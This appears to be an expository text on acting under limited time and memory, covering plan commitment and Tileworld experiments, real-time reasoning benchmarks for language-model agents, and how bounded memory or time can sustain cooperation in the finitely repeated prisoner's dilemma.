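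Davis and Marcus gave examples of serious errors that limited computing power doesn't seem to explain, such as parachutists forgetting to pull their ripcords. Lieder and Griffiths answered that a good strategy performs well on average across the situations it is adapted to, but can still fail badly in some of them. They suggested that human memory may suit the environments in which people evolved, where people needed to find their way but didn't need to remember ten-digit numbers. They may be right, but this explanation lets the researcher choose the set of problems as well as how heavily computation counts against a strategy. To test the explanation, researchers would need evidence about those environments that doesn't come from the memory failures they are trying to explain.

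## Acting while the world keeps changing

The mail sorter has to finish before the next letter arrives, but the zip code stays the same while the machine reads it. A driver looking for a gap in traffic has a harder problem, because the gap may close while the driver is judging it. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider et al., 2026) calls this the stale state problem. An agent that reasons from outdated information may reach a good answer for a situation that no longer exists.

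Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the assumptions the agent started with.

One response is to think for less time. The earlier procedure gives answers with an average quality of 5 after one second, 7.5 after two and 8.75 after three. If each second carries a 10% chance of a change that makes the answer worthless, the best time to stop is after three seconds, when the expected quality is 0.9³ × 8.75, or about 6.4. If the chance is 30%, it is better to stop after two seconds, when the expected quality is 0.7² × 7.5, or about 3.7.

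This calculation assumes the agent doesn't look at the world again until it finishes thinking. An agent can also react directly to what it sees, settle on a plan and ignore most changes, or keep watching and acting while it thinks.

### Reacting without a plan

Early planning programs usually worked out a whole plan before acting, on the assumption that nothing would change in the meantime. In the mid-1980s some researchers began to argue that this approach was fundamentally flawed, because planning took too much computation for real-time use and much everyday behavior doesn't seem to involve any abstract deliberation. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, call the roboticist Rodney Brooks the best known of these critics.

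Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, describes mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Each robot ran several simple processes in parallel, without a central planner, and each process linked the sensors directly to action. In one early robot, one process steered away from obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a third headed for distant places. The robot responded to what its sensors detected at that moment, so it had no detailed map to go out of date. Critics accused Brooks of rejecting every kind of internal model. He replied, in a passage that appears in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, that a robot could have "partial models of the world".

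Philip Agre and David Chapman applied a similar idea to a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Their program, Pengi, picked out objects by their current role, such as the bee chasing the penguin, and chose its next move accordingly, without planning ahead or keeping track of every bee. *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* describes a reactive system as one that constantly monitors a changing environment and responds instantly. A fielder who uses the gaze heuristic also responds this way, without predicting where the ball will land, and so can adjust if a gust of wind moves it.

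The drawback of a purely reactive agent is that someone has to work out good reactions in advance. Ingrand and Georgeff (1990), in *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems*, doubted that this was practical where different patterns of events call for complex responses. Such an agent can also walk into a trap that a few moments of planning would have revealed.

### Plans as filters on deliberation

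The philosopher Bratman and the AI researchers Israel and Pollack thought that agents needed plans because their computing power was limited. Someone who has decided to go to a meeting at one o'clock doesn't have to keep reconsidering how best to spend the afternoon. They can work out how to get there, ignore invitations that clash with it, and arrange the rest of the day around it. This kind of commitment reduces how much the agent has to think, while other kinds are meant to influence other agents.

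Plans should also be incomplete, because details fixed too early may turn out to be useless. A person can decide to buy a book today and leave until later how to get to the shop and how to pay.

In the design that Bratman and colleagues propose, an agent deals with a new option as follows:

1. It makes a quick check of whether the option is compatible with its plans.
2. If the option is compatible, the agent weighs it in the usual way.
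3. If the option conflicts with a plan, the agent drops it without weighing it, unless the option meets a condition for overriding the filter. A large saving might be one such condition.
4. If the option meets that condition, the agent weighs it against the plan. It may still keep the plan.

Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a blank screen by replacing the picture tube, and brings a new tube along. They call Rosie cautious when it reconsiders the plan and bold when it doesn't. Either can be a mistake:

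| What Rosie finds | Reconsiders? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned right down | Yes | Turns it up and saves a tube, so caution pays |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Yes | Deciding costs more than the repair saves, so caution doesn't pay |
| The old tube is repairable but will soon fail again | Yes | Replaces it as planned, so caution doesn't pay |
| There is a spare tube of another type, which is worse | No | Saves time, so boldness pays |
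| The spare is slightly better, and comparing the two would be easy | No | Misses a gain, so boldness doesn't pay |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would hold up important work | No | Saves more than it loses, so boldness pays |

Ideally, Rosie would reconsider its plan only when doing so was worth the computation. But no filter can achieve this every time. If one did, further deliberation would be pointless, because Rosie could switch plans whenever an option got past the filter. A designer therefore has to accept that Rosie will sometimes reconsider when it shouldn't and sometimes fail to reconsider when it should, and that reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever there might be a way to avoid using one, even though this will sometimes waste time. If two tubes are almost identical, it should probably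 use the one it brought.

### Tileworld

*Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated world for testing how much commitment is best. Experimenters can vary both the agent and its surroundings. The agent moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and disappear as it works.

Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, sets out the rules that their agent used. When it deliberated, it could estimate the value of a hole as

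score ÷ (distance to the hole + 2 × total distance from the hole to the tiles it needs).

Its simpler filter let the agent reconsider only if a new hole's score beat the current one's by more than a set number of points. Suppose the agent is heading for a 10-point hole 4 squares away that needs two tiles, which lie 1 and 2 squares from the hole. The hole's estimated value is its score divided by the sum of its distance from the agent and twice each tile's distance from the hole, or 10 / (4 + 2 + 4) = 1. Then a 15-point hole appears 14 squares away, with tiles 3 and 5 squares from it. Its estimated value is 15 / (14 + 6 + 10) = 0.5. With a threshold of 3 points, the agent stops to compare the holes and then carries on as before. A threshold of 8 would avoid this wasted effort, but the agent would also ignore a 15-point hole right beside it.

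Cariani objects that a rule based on points is too closely tied to this one task. More general rules, such as comparing the overall desirability of two goals, can take nearly as much computation as the deliberation they are supposed to save. He suggests that an agent reconsider when a conflicting option is good enough on any single feature the agent can judge with almost no computation. In Tileworld, that feature could be a hole's score or how close it is.

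In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents that reconsidered at every tick, after a fixed number of ticks, or only when they finished their current plan. The agents that finished their plans did best in slowly changing worlds, because they wasted no time on deliberation, while those that reconsidered at every tick did best in worlds that changed very fast.

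A simple calculation shows how this reversal can happen. Suppose the next hole is always 20 steps away and each step takes one tick. One agent walks all the way before checking that the hole is still there. The other checks after every step, which takes a fifth of a tick, and heads for a new hole as soon as the old one vanishes. In 1,000 ticks they fill about this many holes:

| Chance that a hole vanishes in each tick | Committed agent | Agent that keeps checking |
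|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | 37 |
| 10% | 6 | 9 |

In the slow world, the agent learns nothing new from most checks, while in the fast world the committed agent spends most of its time walking to holes that have disappeared. The result also depends on how long each check takes. If a check took half a tick, the committed agent would win at both speeds, by 41 to 28 in the slow world and 6 to 4 in the fast one.

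A larger experiment, in Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, gave a somewhat different result. It tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate. Its advantage grew and then shrank as the world changed faster, and at the slowest and fastest rates it was small enough to be due to chance.

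Pollack attributes the peak to two opposing effects. Faster change brings more new options and leaves less time to consider them, so filtering helps more. But an agent in a fast world completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so missing a good one matters more. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at nearly everything.

Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents did best in fast-changing worlds, but Pollack's did not. This may be because reconsidering took more effort in Pollack's version, where agents also had to manage fuel, match the shapes of tiles to holes and build stockpiles. It may also be because her agents filtered options as they appeared, while Kinny and Georgeff's reconsidered at fixed times.

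Tileworld is a deliberately artificial game in which an experimenter can change the speed of the world and leave everything else alone. Experiments with small games like this can show that speed affects how much commitment is best, but not where a real warehouse or hospital would fall on the same scale.

### Thinking and acting in parallel

An agent that can watch the world while it deliberates doesn't have to choose between planning and reacting. An early example was the Procedural Reasoning System, which Ingrand and Georgeff describe. It worked in short cycles and stored its methods for making decisions in the same form as its plans for acting. A new event could interrupt either, so the system detected events within a limited time, however complicated its current decision. This did not guarantee a timely response, which its designers still had to plan for.

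*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tried a parallel design with language models. These models write text in small units called tokens, and many write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The time they take is almost proportional to the number of tokens, so the researchers measured time in tokens. In their Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a game moves forward one step after a set number of tokens. If the agent has not chosen a move by then, the game applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

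The gym has three games. In Freeway the player crosses a road full of moving cars, in Snake it steers a growing snake towards food that soon disappears, and in Overcooked it cooks with a partner who acts independently.

The AgileThinker agent runs two models at once. A planning model keeps reasoning at length, even though the game has changed since it started. Near the end of each step, a second model reads the latest game state and the planner's unfinished reasoning, then picks a move before the step ends. If a step lasts 8,000 tokens and the second model has a budget of 2,000, it starts after 6,000.

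One game of Snake shows what the second model gains from the first. An agent that only reacted went for the nearest food, which made a crash three moves later certain. An agent that only planned had worked out that this food led to a trap, but it was still analysing a position from two steps earlier. AgileThinker used its planner's warning and turned towards safer food.

Wen and colleagues scored the agents from 0 to 1 and averaged the results over the three games. As the games went from easy to hard, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15, and AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. When they shortened each step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05, and AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58.

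AgileThinker also won when the games ran on an ordinary clock. It scored 0.88 in Freeway, 0.45 in Snake and 0.89 in Overcooked, while the best single-model agent scored 0.24, 0.37 and 0.57. However, each step lasted six minutes, which is far slower than an arcade game. AgileThinker also ran two models, so it did more computation than its rivals in the same time, and the results don't show whether it would win with equal computing power.

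### Realtime-Bench

A later test used stronger models and much faster tasks. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 50 tasks, 30 on simulated websites and 20 in games. One task was to win a live auction without bidding over $3,600, and another was to steer a snake to five apples. The models received at most one screenshot per second.

To separate skill at the tasks from speed, the researchers used three clocks:

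- **Wall Clock:** the task continues in real time while the model computes its answer, including any delay on the provider's servers.
- **Paused Clock:** the task stops while the model computes.
- **Token Clock:** the task moves forward one second for every 64 tokens the model writes, however fast the servers are. A model that writes 320 tokens before acting therefore acts five seconds late.

They also set the models to low or high reasoning effort. Two of the models had these success rates:

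| Clock | Claude Opus 5, low effort | Claude Opus 5, high effort | Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused | 62% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Token | 44% | 30% | 54% | 34% |
| Wall | 18% | 14% | 28% | 24% |

At high effort, Claude Opus 5 fell from 70% with the clock paused to 14% with it running. The 14% comes from a single run, and the average over three runs was about 13%. Slow servers can't explain the whole drop, because the model also fell to 30% on the Token Clock, which doesn't depend on server speed.

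With the clock paused, more reasoning helped all six models that took this part of the test. On the Token Clock, more reasoning made both models in the table much worse but raised the score of another model, Kimi K3, from 24% to 36%. The smaller differences on the Wall Clock are less reliable because some models' scores varied by 10 points or more between runs.

GPT-6 Astra was the best model in real time, taking about four seconds per decision. It succeeded on 44% of tasks in its best run and about 43% on average, and it completed 36% of the tasks in all three runs. A fast model still needs skill at the task. Jev 1.13, which chooses from a list of possible actions and attempted only the web tasks, took less than half a second per decision but succeeded on far fewer of them.

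Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra classify the failures on the Wall Clock. It attributed 19% of the failures it could classify to thinking for too long, 13% to acting when the model should have waited or the reverse, and 9% to losing track of changes. In one case of thinking for too long, Gemini 3.8 Flash kept rechecking its coordinates in a board game with a 10-second limit per move and took 12.5 seconds over its first move.

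Another failure shows that fresh information doesn't always solve the stale state problem. GPT-5.6 Sol had to close bookings for cancelled cruises. It closed them correctly, but an update then reopened one. Six seconds later, the model received a screenshot showing the change, but it moved on and left the cruise open for booking.

The researchers also paid 27 people to try the tasks, with five attempts at each task. People succeeded in 72% of their attempts at the games, compared with 32% for the best model. On the web tasks, people succeeded only 7% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-6 Astra. Across all 50 tasks, the human average was about 33%, below GPT-6 Astra's but well above most models'.

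People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, compared with 2.9 seconds or more for the models, which helps explain why people did better in the games. The models were also at a disadvantage because they were limited to one screenshot per second. On the websites, people had to apply unfamiliar rules under time pressure. They could read the instructions beforehand for as long as they liked, but someone who used such a site every day might do much better than 7%.

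### Training under time pressure

Language models usually learn to reason on tasks that stay the same while they work, such as mathematics problems. In November 2026, Schneider and colleagues reported the results of training a small model on games that kept moving while it reasoned. They trained Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on Snake and on Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road. As in Wen and colleagues' gym, each game moved forward after a set number of tokens.

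They combined three techniques. First, the model trained in games that kept moving while it reasoned, so it lost reward if it took too long. Second, each new state of the game appeared in the middle of the model's reasoning, instead of only after its next move. If a car changed position, the model could change its planned move before acting. Third, the games started slowly and sped up during training. The time for each step shrank by about a fifth at a time, from 1,600 tokens to as few as 50.

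The table shows the rewards in Snake with each added technique. A reward of 1 means the model collected everything it was supposed to. The new task, which was not part of the training, was to eat five numbered items in order.

| Training | Familiar tasks, 200 tokens per step | Familiar tasks, 50 tokens per step | New task, 200 tokens per step | New task, 50 tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
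| Games that wait | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Games that keep moving | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Also seeing changes while reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Also speeding up gradually | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

At the tightest setting, reward on familiar tasks rose from 0.02 to 0.85, and most of the gain came from practicing in games that kept moving. Seeing changes while reasoning helped much more at 200 tokens per step than at 50. On the new task at 50 tokens per step, the full method reached a reward of only 0.60, so some of what the model had learned did not carry over.

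Results from Frogger suggest that the model had learned when to stop thinking, not just to think less. The researchers compared it with a model they had trained with a fixed limit on its reasoning, which forced it to move at every step. On a new task with 200 tokens per step, the model with the fixed limit won 28% of its games and lost the rest by making bad moves, while the model that could choose how long to think won 92%. With 50 tokens per step, they won 24% and 69% respectively.

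AgileThinker did poorly in these tests, with an average reward of 0.18 on new tasks. But it used the small model and had at most 400 tokens per step, whereas Wen and colleagues had used much larger models and at least 4,000. Its planner had little time to produce anything useful before the game moved on.

The training method requires control over how fast the environment changes, which a designer has in a game or simulator but not on a real road. Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model, in simple games that measured time in tokens. Their results show that a model can learn to balance thinking against acting, but they don't show whether the same training would help a larger model with the auctions and bookings in Realtime-Bench.

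## Cooperation between players with limited memory or time

Limits on memory or time can leave both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma better off, because these limits can stop each player from working out when to betray the other. In Snake and Frogger, by contrast, a limit on thinking time can only hurt the agent.

### Backward induction

Suppose two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times. As before, each gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets −5. Backward induction means solving such a game from the last round to the first:

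1. In round 100, defecting pays 2 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. No later round remains in which the other player could retaliate, so both defect.
2. In round 99, both players know that they will defect in round 100 whatever happens now. Cooperating in round 99 therefore earns no reward later, so both defect.
3. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to round 1.

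Each player ends up with −300, although constant cooperation would have given each of them 300.

A shorter proof shows that no Nash equilibrium can include any cooperation. If one did, there would be a last round in which either player might cooperate. A player who might cooperate in that round could keep the same plan for the earlier rounds and defect from that round on. This would gain 2 immediately and lose nothing later, since the other player was already going to defect in every later round.

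The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The game has a last round, and both players know when it will come.
- Each player knows the other's options and motives, and both will take any gain, however small.
- A player can carry out any plan, including one that changes in a particular round.
- A complicated plan costs no more than a simple one.
- A complicated plan takes no longer to carry out.

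The assumption that players can carry out any plan is stronger than it looks. A complete plan for 100 rounds must give a move for every sequence of moves the other player might have made, about 10³⁰ in all. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, the game theorist Abraham Neyman remarks that writing down the number of possible plans would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

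### Players who cannot count to the last round

A finite automaton can model a player with limited memory. It begins the game in a particular state. Each state specifies a move, and the other player's reply determines the next state. An automaton's size is its number of states. A 1983 conversation with Alan Hoffman revived Neyman's interest in the subject. In the early 1950s, Hoffman had wondered what game theorists would make of engineers playing tic-tac-toe on an early computer called SEAC. A fair game could become unfair when the players were limited by their programs.

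Always defecting takes one state. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, takes two, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

Against a tit-for-tat player, the only way to beat constant cooperation over 100 rounds is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which gains 2. Defecting earlier also gains 2 but then loses at least 6, because the other player retaliates. An automaton needs 100 states to defect only in the last round. The tit-for-tat player cooperates in every round, so its moves don't show which round it is, and the automaton has to count by moving to a new state each round. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat the same cycle of cooperation and never defect.

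According to *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, tit-for-tat is an equilibrium in a game of n rounds if the players are automata that must have at least 2 and fewer than n states. In a 100-round game, for example, neither player can improve on tit-for-tat when the other uses it, provided both have at least 2 but fewer than 100 states. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout.

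Limiting players' memory drops the assumption that they can carry out any plan, but the limit here is very tight. Nearly all people and all computers have at least seven bits of memory, which have 128 possible settings, enough to count to 100.

### Filling the other player's memory

Neyman proved in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that cooperation is possible even when both players have far more states than they need for counting. Let T be the number of rounds, and let m₁ and m₂ be the largest numbers of states that the two players may use. For every positive whole number k there is a length T₀ such that, if T ≥ T₀ and

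T^(1/k) ≤ min(m₁, m₂) ≤ max(m₁, m₂) ≤ Tᵏ,

then the game has an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff per round is within 1/k of the payoff from mutual cooperation. The players may choose their automata at random.

With k = 10, for example, each player can average at least 2.9 per round if the number of rounds, T, is large enough and both players have between T^(1/10) and T¹⁰ states. For a game of 1,000 rounds, the upper limit would be 10³⁰ states. The theorem guarantees that a sufficient length T₀ exists, but does not establish whether 1,000 rounds would be enough.

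A player with this many states could easily count to the last round if the states were free for counting. In equilibrium, each player keeps the other's memory busy. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, Rubinstein (2021) describes the players as beginning with a string of moves that acts as "a password to heaven". The Illinois slides outline a later version of the idea by the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis:

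1. Each player picks a random sequence of moves, called a business card, and plays it in the opening rounds.
2. The players then spend the same number of rounds evening out any difference in score. Otherwise each would want a card full of defections.
3. They cooperate for a number of rounds.
4. They prove that they remember both cards. At each position they could, for example, cooperate if the cards have the same move there and defect if they don't. They then return to step 3.
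5. If either player departs from this routine, the other defects for the rest of the game.

In step 4, two players who remember the cards make identical moves, while one who has forgotten has to guess.

A simplified example shows why the players have no memory left for counting rounds. Suppose each card has 10 moves, so there are 1,024 possible cards. After the opening, the players repeat a cycle of 90 rounds of cooperation and 10 rounds of proof ten times. During the cycle, a player has to keep track of the other's card and the current position, which takes 1,024 × 100 = 102,400 states. Suppose each player has this many states, plus a few more for the opening. Counting to the end of the game, just over 1,000 rounds, would take only about a hundredth of them, but the routine already uses them all.

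A player would need 1,000 states per card instead of 100 to count all ten cycles, and could free enough for one card by giving up the states for nine others. If the other player then had the chosen card, defecting in the last round could gain 2. But a player who met one of the nine forgotten cards would almost certainly fail the first proof and face defection for the remaining 900 rounds, losing about 5,000. Meeting a forgotten card is nine times as likely as meeting the chosen one, so the expected loss is far larger than the expected gain.

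The proofs lower the average payoff over the cycle from 3 to 2.7. The random cards make about half of the proof rounds mutual defections, so the average payoff in proof rounds is 0. Longer stretches of cooperation would bring the overall average closer to 3.

Each extra move on a card doubles the number of possible cards, so a short opening can fill a very large memory. But filling a memory of about 2¹⁰⁰ states would take a card nearly 100 moves long, which would leave almost no time to cooperate in a 100-round game.

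Neyman's survey also gives a size above which memory limits no longer affect equilibrium payoffs. For every game there is a constant c such that this holds if each player has at least e^(cT) states. In the T-round prisoner's dilemma, 2ᵀ − 1 states are enough to carry out any plan, because an automaton can then have a separate state for every sequence of moves it might have seen. Backward induction therefore applies again, and both players always defect.

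Results for the cases in between are more general than the 1985 theorem. Neyman (1998), in *Finitely repeated games with finite automata*, shows that cooperation remains possible if at least one player's memory limit grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game. The other player may have far more memory, but Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that in some games a player with exponentially more memory can exploit an opponent.

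### When every state has a cost

Neyman's players face no penalty for using all the states they have. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) lets players use as many states as they like but assumes they prefer to use fewer. Players care first about their average payoff and, between two automata that earn the same, choose the one with fewer states. The game also goes on forever, so backward induction has no last round to start from.

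Players can easily sustain cooperation in an endless game if states are free. Each can use the grim strategy, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. Rubinstein found that even a tiny cost for states can undermine this cooperation. In his 2021 account, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

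The grim strategy needs two states, "friendly" and "punishment". When two grim players meet, neither ever uses the punishment state, so either can benefit from a simpler strategy without it. A player who drops it always cooperates, so the other can defect in every round without being punished. Tit-for-tat has the same problem, because two tit-for-tat players never use the state for defecting.

A threat can therefore survive only if the players also use the state behind it for something else. Rubinstein gives two examples:

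| Arrangement | How it works | Average payoff each |
|---|---|---|
| Give and take | The players take turns defecting against a cooperator. A player whose turn it is to take keeps defecting until the other gives. | 2 |
| Showing off | Both players defect in the first round, then cooperate. If one defects later, the other returns to defecting until both have defected in the same round. | 3 |

Both automata in each arrangement have two states, and neither player can do as well with a one-state automaton. For example, against a player who shows off first, always defecting earns 1 and 4 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5, while always cooperating earns nothing.

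Whether showing off works depends on when players may change their automata. The 1986 paper assumes they can do so at any time. After the first round, neither player expects to use the defecting state again, so either would drop it, and cooperation would collapse as it does with the grim strategy. The only stable outcomes are constant defection and various patterns of give and take. Rubinstein compares the loss of the unused state to the way institutions and human abilities decay when nobody uses them.

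*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) analyzes the version in which players choose their automata once, before the game starts. Showing off is an equilibrium in this version. In every equilibrium, the two automata have the same number of states, and the average payoffs come from mixing either mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or the two outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects.

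Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, prove a similar result for programs in general. If every extra state lowers a player's utility, every program in an equilibrium reaches all of its states. They also suggest thinking of states as hardware and the rules for moving between them as software, so that an agent mid-game must use the hardware it already has. On this view, a player would gain nothing by dropping a state after the first round, and showing off would remain stable.

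The conclusion also depends on whether players can choose at random. Hernández and Solan (2014) prove in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* that if memory is costly and players can use mixed automata, which involve random choice, the possible equilibrium payoffs are again all those available without memory costs. A player who might face any of several automata has a reason to keep states that only some of them would trigger.

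### Tit-for-tat when memory has a cost

Halpern and Pass return to a game with a known last round and drop only the assumption that players can use complicated plans without penalty. They argue that the equilibria found by Neyman and by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis explain human cooperation poorly because they require large automata and elaborate strategies. In Halpern and Pass's model, players can cooperate by using tit-for-tat.

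A program incurs a penalty of at least α if it uses memory and no penalty otherwise. Tit-for-tat counts as using no memory, because each player receives the other's last move as a signal and only has to copy it. Later payoffs also count for less, so a payoff of r in round m is worth δᵐr, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The payoffs are 3, −3, 5 and −5 again. Halpern and Pass show that it is an equilibrium for both players to use tit-for-tat if the game has N > 2 rounds, δ > 0.5 and

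α ≥ 2δᴺ.

A player facing tit-for-tat could try to do better in three ways:

- **Defecting only in the last round.** This gains 2, which is worth 2δᴺ after discounting. But the player has to keep track of the round number, which takes memory and costs at least α. The condition above makes this unprofitable.
- **Defecting earlier.** A defection in round k gains 2δᵏ but loses at least 6δᵏ⁺¹ when the other player retaliates. With δ above 0.5, the loss is always larger.
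- **Defecting at random, without memory.** A player without memory can't tell the last round from the one before, so a first defection is at least as likely in round N − 1 as in round N. If p is the chance that the first defection comes in the last round, the expected gain is at most pδᴺ⁻¹(2 − 4δ), which is negative when δ is above 0.5.

With δ = 0.9 and 100 rounds, cooperating throughout is worth about 27, and defecting in the last round adds only 2 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00005, so even a tiny memory cost is enough to deter it. In a 10-round game the gain is about 0.7, so memory would have to cost at least that much. If memory costs 0.01, tit-for-tat is an equilibrium in games of 51 rounds or more.

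Most of this effect comes from discounting. A discount factor of 0.9 makes a payoff in round 100 worth about 1/34,000 as much as in round 1, which is implausible for someone playing for an hour in a laboratory. With a factor of 0.999, the last defection gains about 1.8, so remembering the round number would have to reduce the player's payoff by at least 1.8. That is still less than 1% of the roughly 285 the player gets from cooperating, and may be a reasonable reduction for the effort of counting carefully to 100.

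The equilibrium also depends on the assumption that tit-for-tat carries no greater penalty than unconditional cooperation, so players have no reason to simplify it. In Rubinstein's model, tit-for-tat needs two states, and players drop the one they don't use. If there were even a small penalty here for copying the other player's last move, a player facing tit-for-tat would avoid it by always cooperating, and the equilibrium would break down.

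Players can cooperate until the last round even if using memory lowers only one player's payoff. In one equilibrium, that player uses tit-for-tat, while the other, who can count rounds without a penalty, cooperates until the last round and then defects. The tit-for-tat player loses 8 in that round, before discounting, but gets 3 in every other round.

Halpern and Pass propose testing the explanation by showing players how many rounds remain. If this changed their behavior, it would suggest that keeping count takes mental effort. They note that competitive swimmers use lap counters. The evidence would not be conclusive, since a counter might also prompt players to think about the end of the game.

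### When checking the time takes time

Mor and Rosenschein, in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, drop the assumption that a complicated plan takes no longer to carry out than a simple one. Their game lasts for a fixed number of clock ticks instead of a fixed number of rounds. At each tick, a player can cooperate, defect or wait. If only one player waits, both get 0 for that tick, and if both wait, they get 0 or slightly less.

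A player needs one tick for each comparison, such as checking whether the other player cooperated or whether the counter has reached N. The players learn N only when the game starts.

If both players use the grim strategy, each makes one comparison per tick to check whether the other has just cooperated, so each can move at every tick. With Rubinstein's payoffs and N = 100, each gets 100 × 3 = 300.

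A player who wants to defect at the last tick has to find out when it is coming. Comparing a counter with N takes an extra tick, during which the player makes no move. The other player treats this silence as a betrayal and defects from then on. Even if the first player checks at exactly the right moment, the result is 98 ticks of cooperation, one of silence and one of mutual defection:

98 × 3 + 0 + 1 = 295.

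This is 5 less than cooperating throughout, so neither player gains by checking. Mor and Rosenschein prove that grim is an equilibrium whenever mutual cooperation pays more than 0. They suggest that an opponent who spends too long computing is probably planning to defect. (Experimenters have tested whether people, too, cooperate more when they decide quickly.)

The proof relies on players being unable to prepare for a particular value of N. A player who knew that the game would last 100 ticks could use a list of 99 cooperations and one defection, with no comparisons, and would score 301 against a grim player. Mor and Rosenschein therefore assume that players have limited memory or time to design their programs. Otherwise a player could write a list for every possible N and pick the right one at the start.

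Players must also be slow relative to the length of the game. In a game of N ticks, the formal version of the model limits a player to fewer than log₂ N elementary operations per tick, each on one binary digit. In a 100-tick game, the limit is six. A modern processor compares 64 digits in a single step, so it would be within the limit only if the game lasted more than 2⁶⁴ ticks, which would take more than 580 years at a billion ticks a second.

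### A free signal of the end

In the mail-sorting problem, the machine detected the next letter in time to act, without watching a clock. Suppose a bell similarly rings at the last tick of Mor and Rosenschein's game, and a player can respond to it without making a comparison. If only one player hears it, that player earns a total of 301 by cooperating for 99 ticks and then defecting. The grim strategy is then no longer a best choice for this player, so the original equilibrium fails.

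If both players hear the bell, cooperation does not unravel back to the start. Both can cooperate for 99 ticks and defect at the bell, earning 298 each. Backward induction implies that they should also defect at tick 99, but the bell has not rung by then, so a player would have to stop and count to know when to defect, and would fall silent and be punished. Stopping to count at tick 98 and then defecting would earn at most 97 × 3 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 293.

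An earlier bell reduces cooperation further. If it always rings with ten ticks left, players can prepare for those ten ticks in advance. By backward induction they defect in all ten, and each gets 90 × 3 + 10 × 1 = 280. If a signal identified every tick, so that players didn't have to count, they would defect from the beginning and get 100 each. Showing players the number of remaining rounds would have the same effect in Halpern and Pass's model, since nobody would need memory to keep count.

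Cooperation doesn't require players to be ignorant of the time throughout the game. It can last as long as finding out how much time remains is too slow or takes too many resources, and real agents often have access to a clock.

### Mistakes and noise

Mor and Rosenschein argue that cooperation based on filling the other player's memory would collapse if there were any noise, meaning that players sometimes make a move by mistake or misread one. In the business card example, a single mistake leads to defection for the rest of the game. If each player makes a wrong move once in 1,000 rounds, the chance that both get through the first 100-round cycle without a mistake is about 82%, but the chance that they get through all ten cycles is about 14%.

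The objection is sound, but it also applies to their own grim strategy, under which one accidental silence ends cooperation. Tit-for-tat does somewhat better. After one mistaken defection, the players take turns retaliating, and each averages 0 per round instead of 3 until another mistake changes the pattern.

Unlike simpler strategies, the memory-filling equilibria have the further weakness that each player must know roughly how much memory the other has. If one player in the example secretly had ten times as many states, that player could remember every card and still count to the end. A card with four more moves would fill the extra memory, but the other player would have to know it was needed.

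Mor and Rosenschein suggest letting players leave a partner who fails to cooperate and look for another. Suppose there is always at least a probability q that a new partner is cooperative, and finding one takes r ticks on average. A player who cooperates and leaves whenever the partner doesn't can expect at least

3N − (1/q) × 3(r + 1)

with Rubinstein's payoffs. If half of all partners are cooperative and each search takes one tick, the player can expect at least 288 in a 100-tick game, compared with 300 for uninterrupted cooperation. This strategy needs no calculation of what other players might do, and one mistake costs a partner instead of the rest of the game. But it does need a supply of cooperative partners, so it can't explain how cooperation gets started.

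### Defection is often still an equilibrium

All these models allow mutual defection as well as cooperation. If one player always defects, the other's best reply is to do the same, a strategy that needs only one state, no memory and no comparisons. In Mor and Rosenschein's game, this holds as long as mutual defection gives a higher payoff than waiting. Neyman's general theorem covers every average payoff from that of mutual defection up to that of mutual cooperation, so limited memory greatly enlarges the set of equilibria without selecting one.

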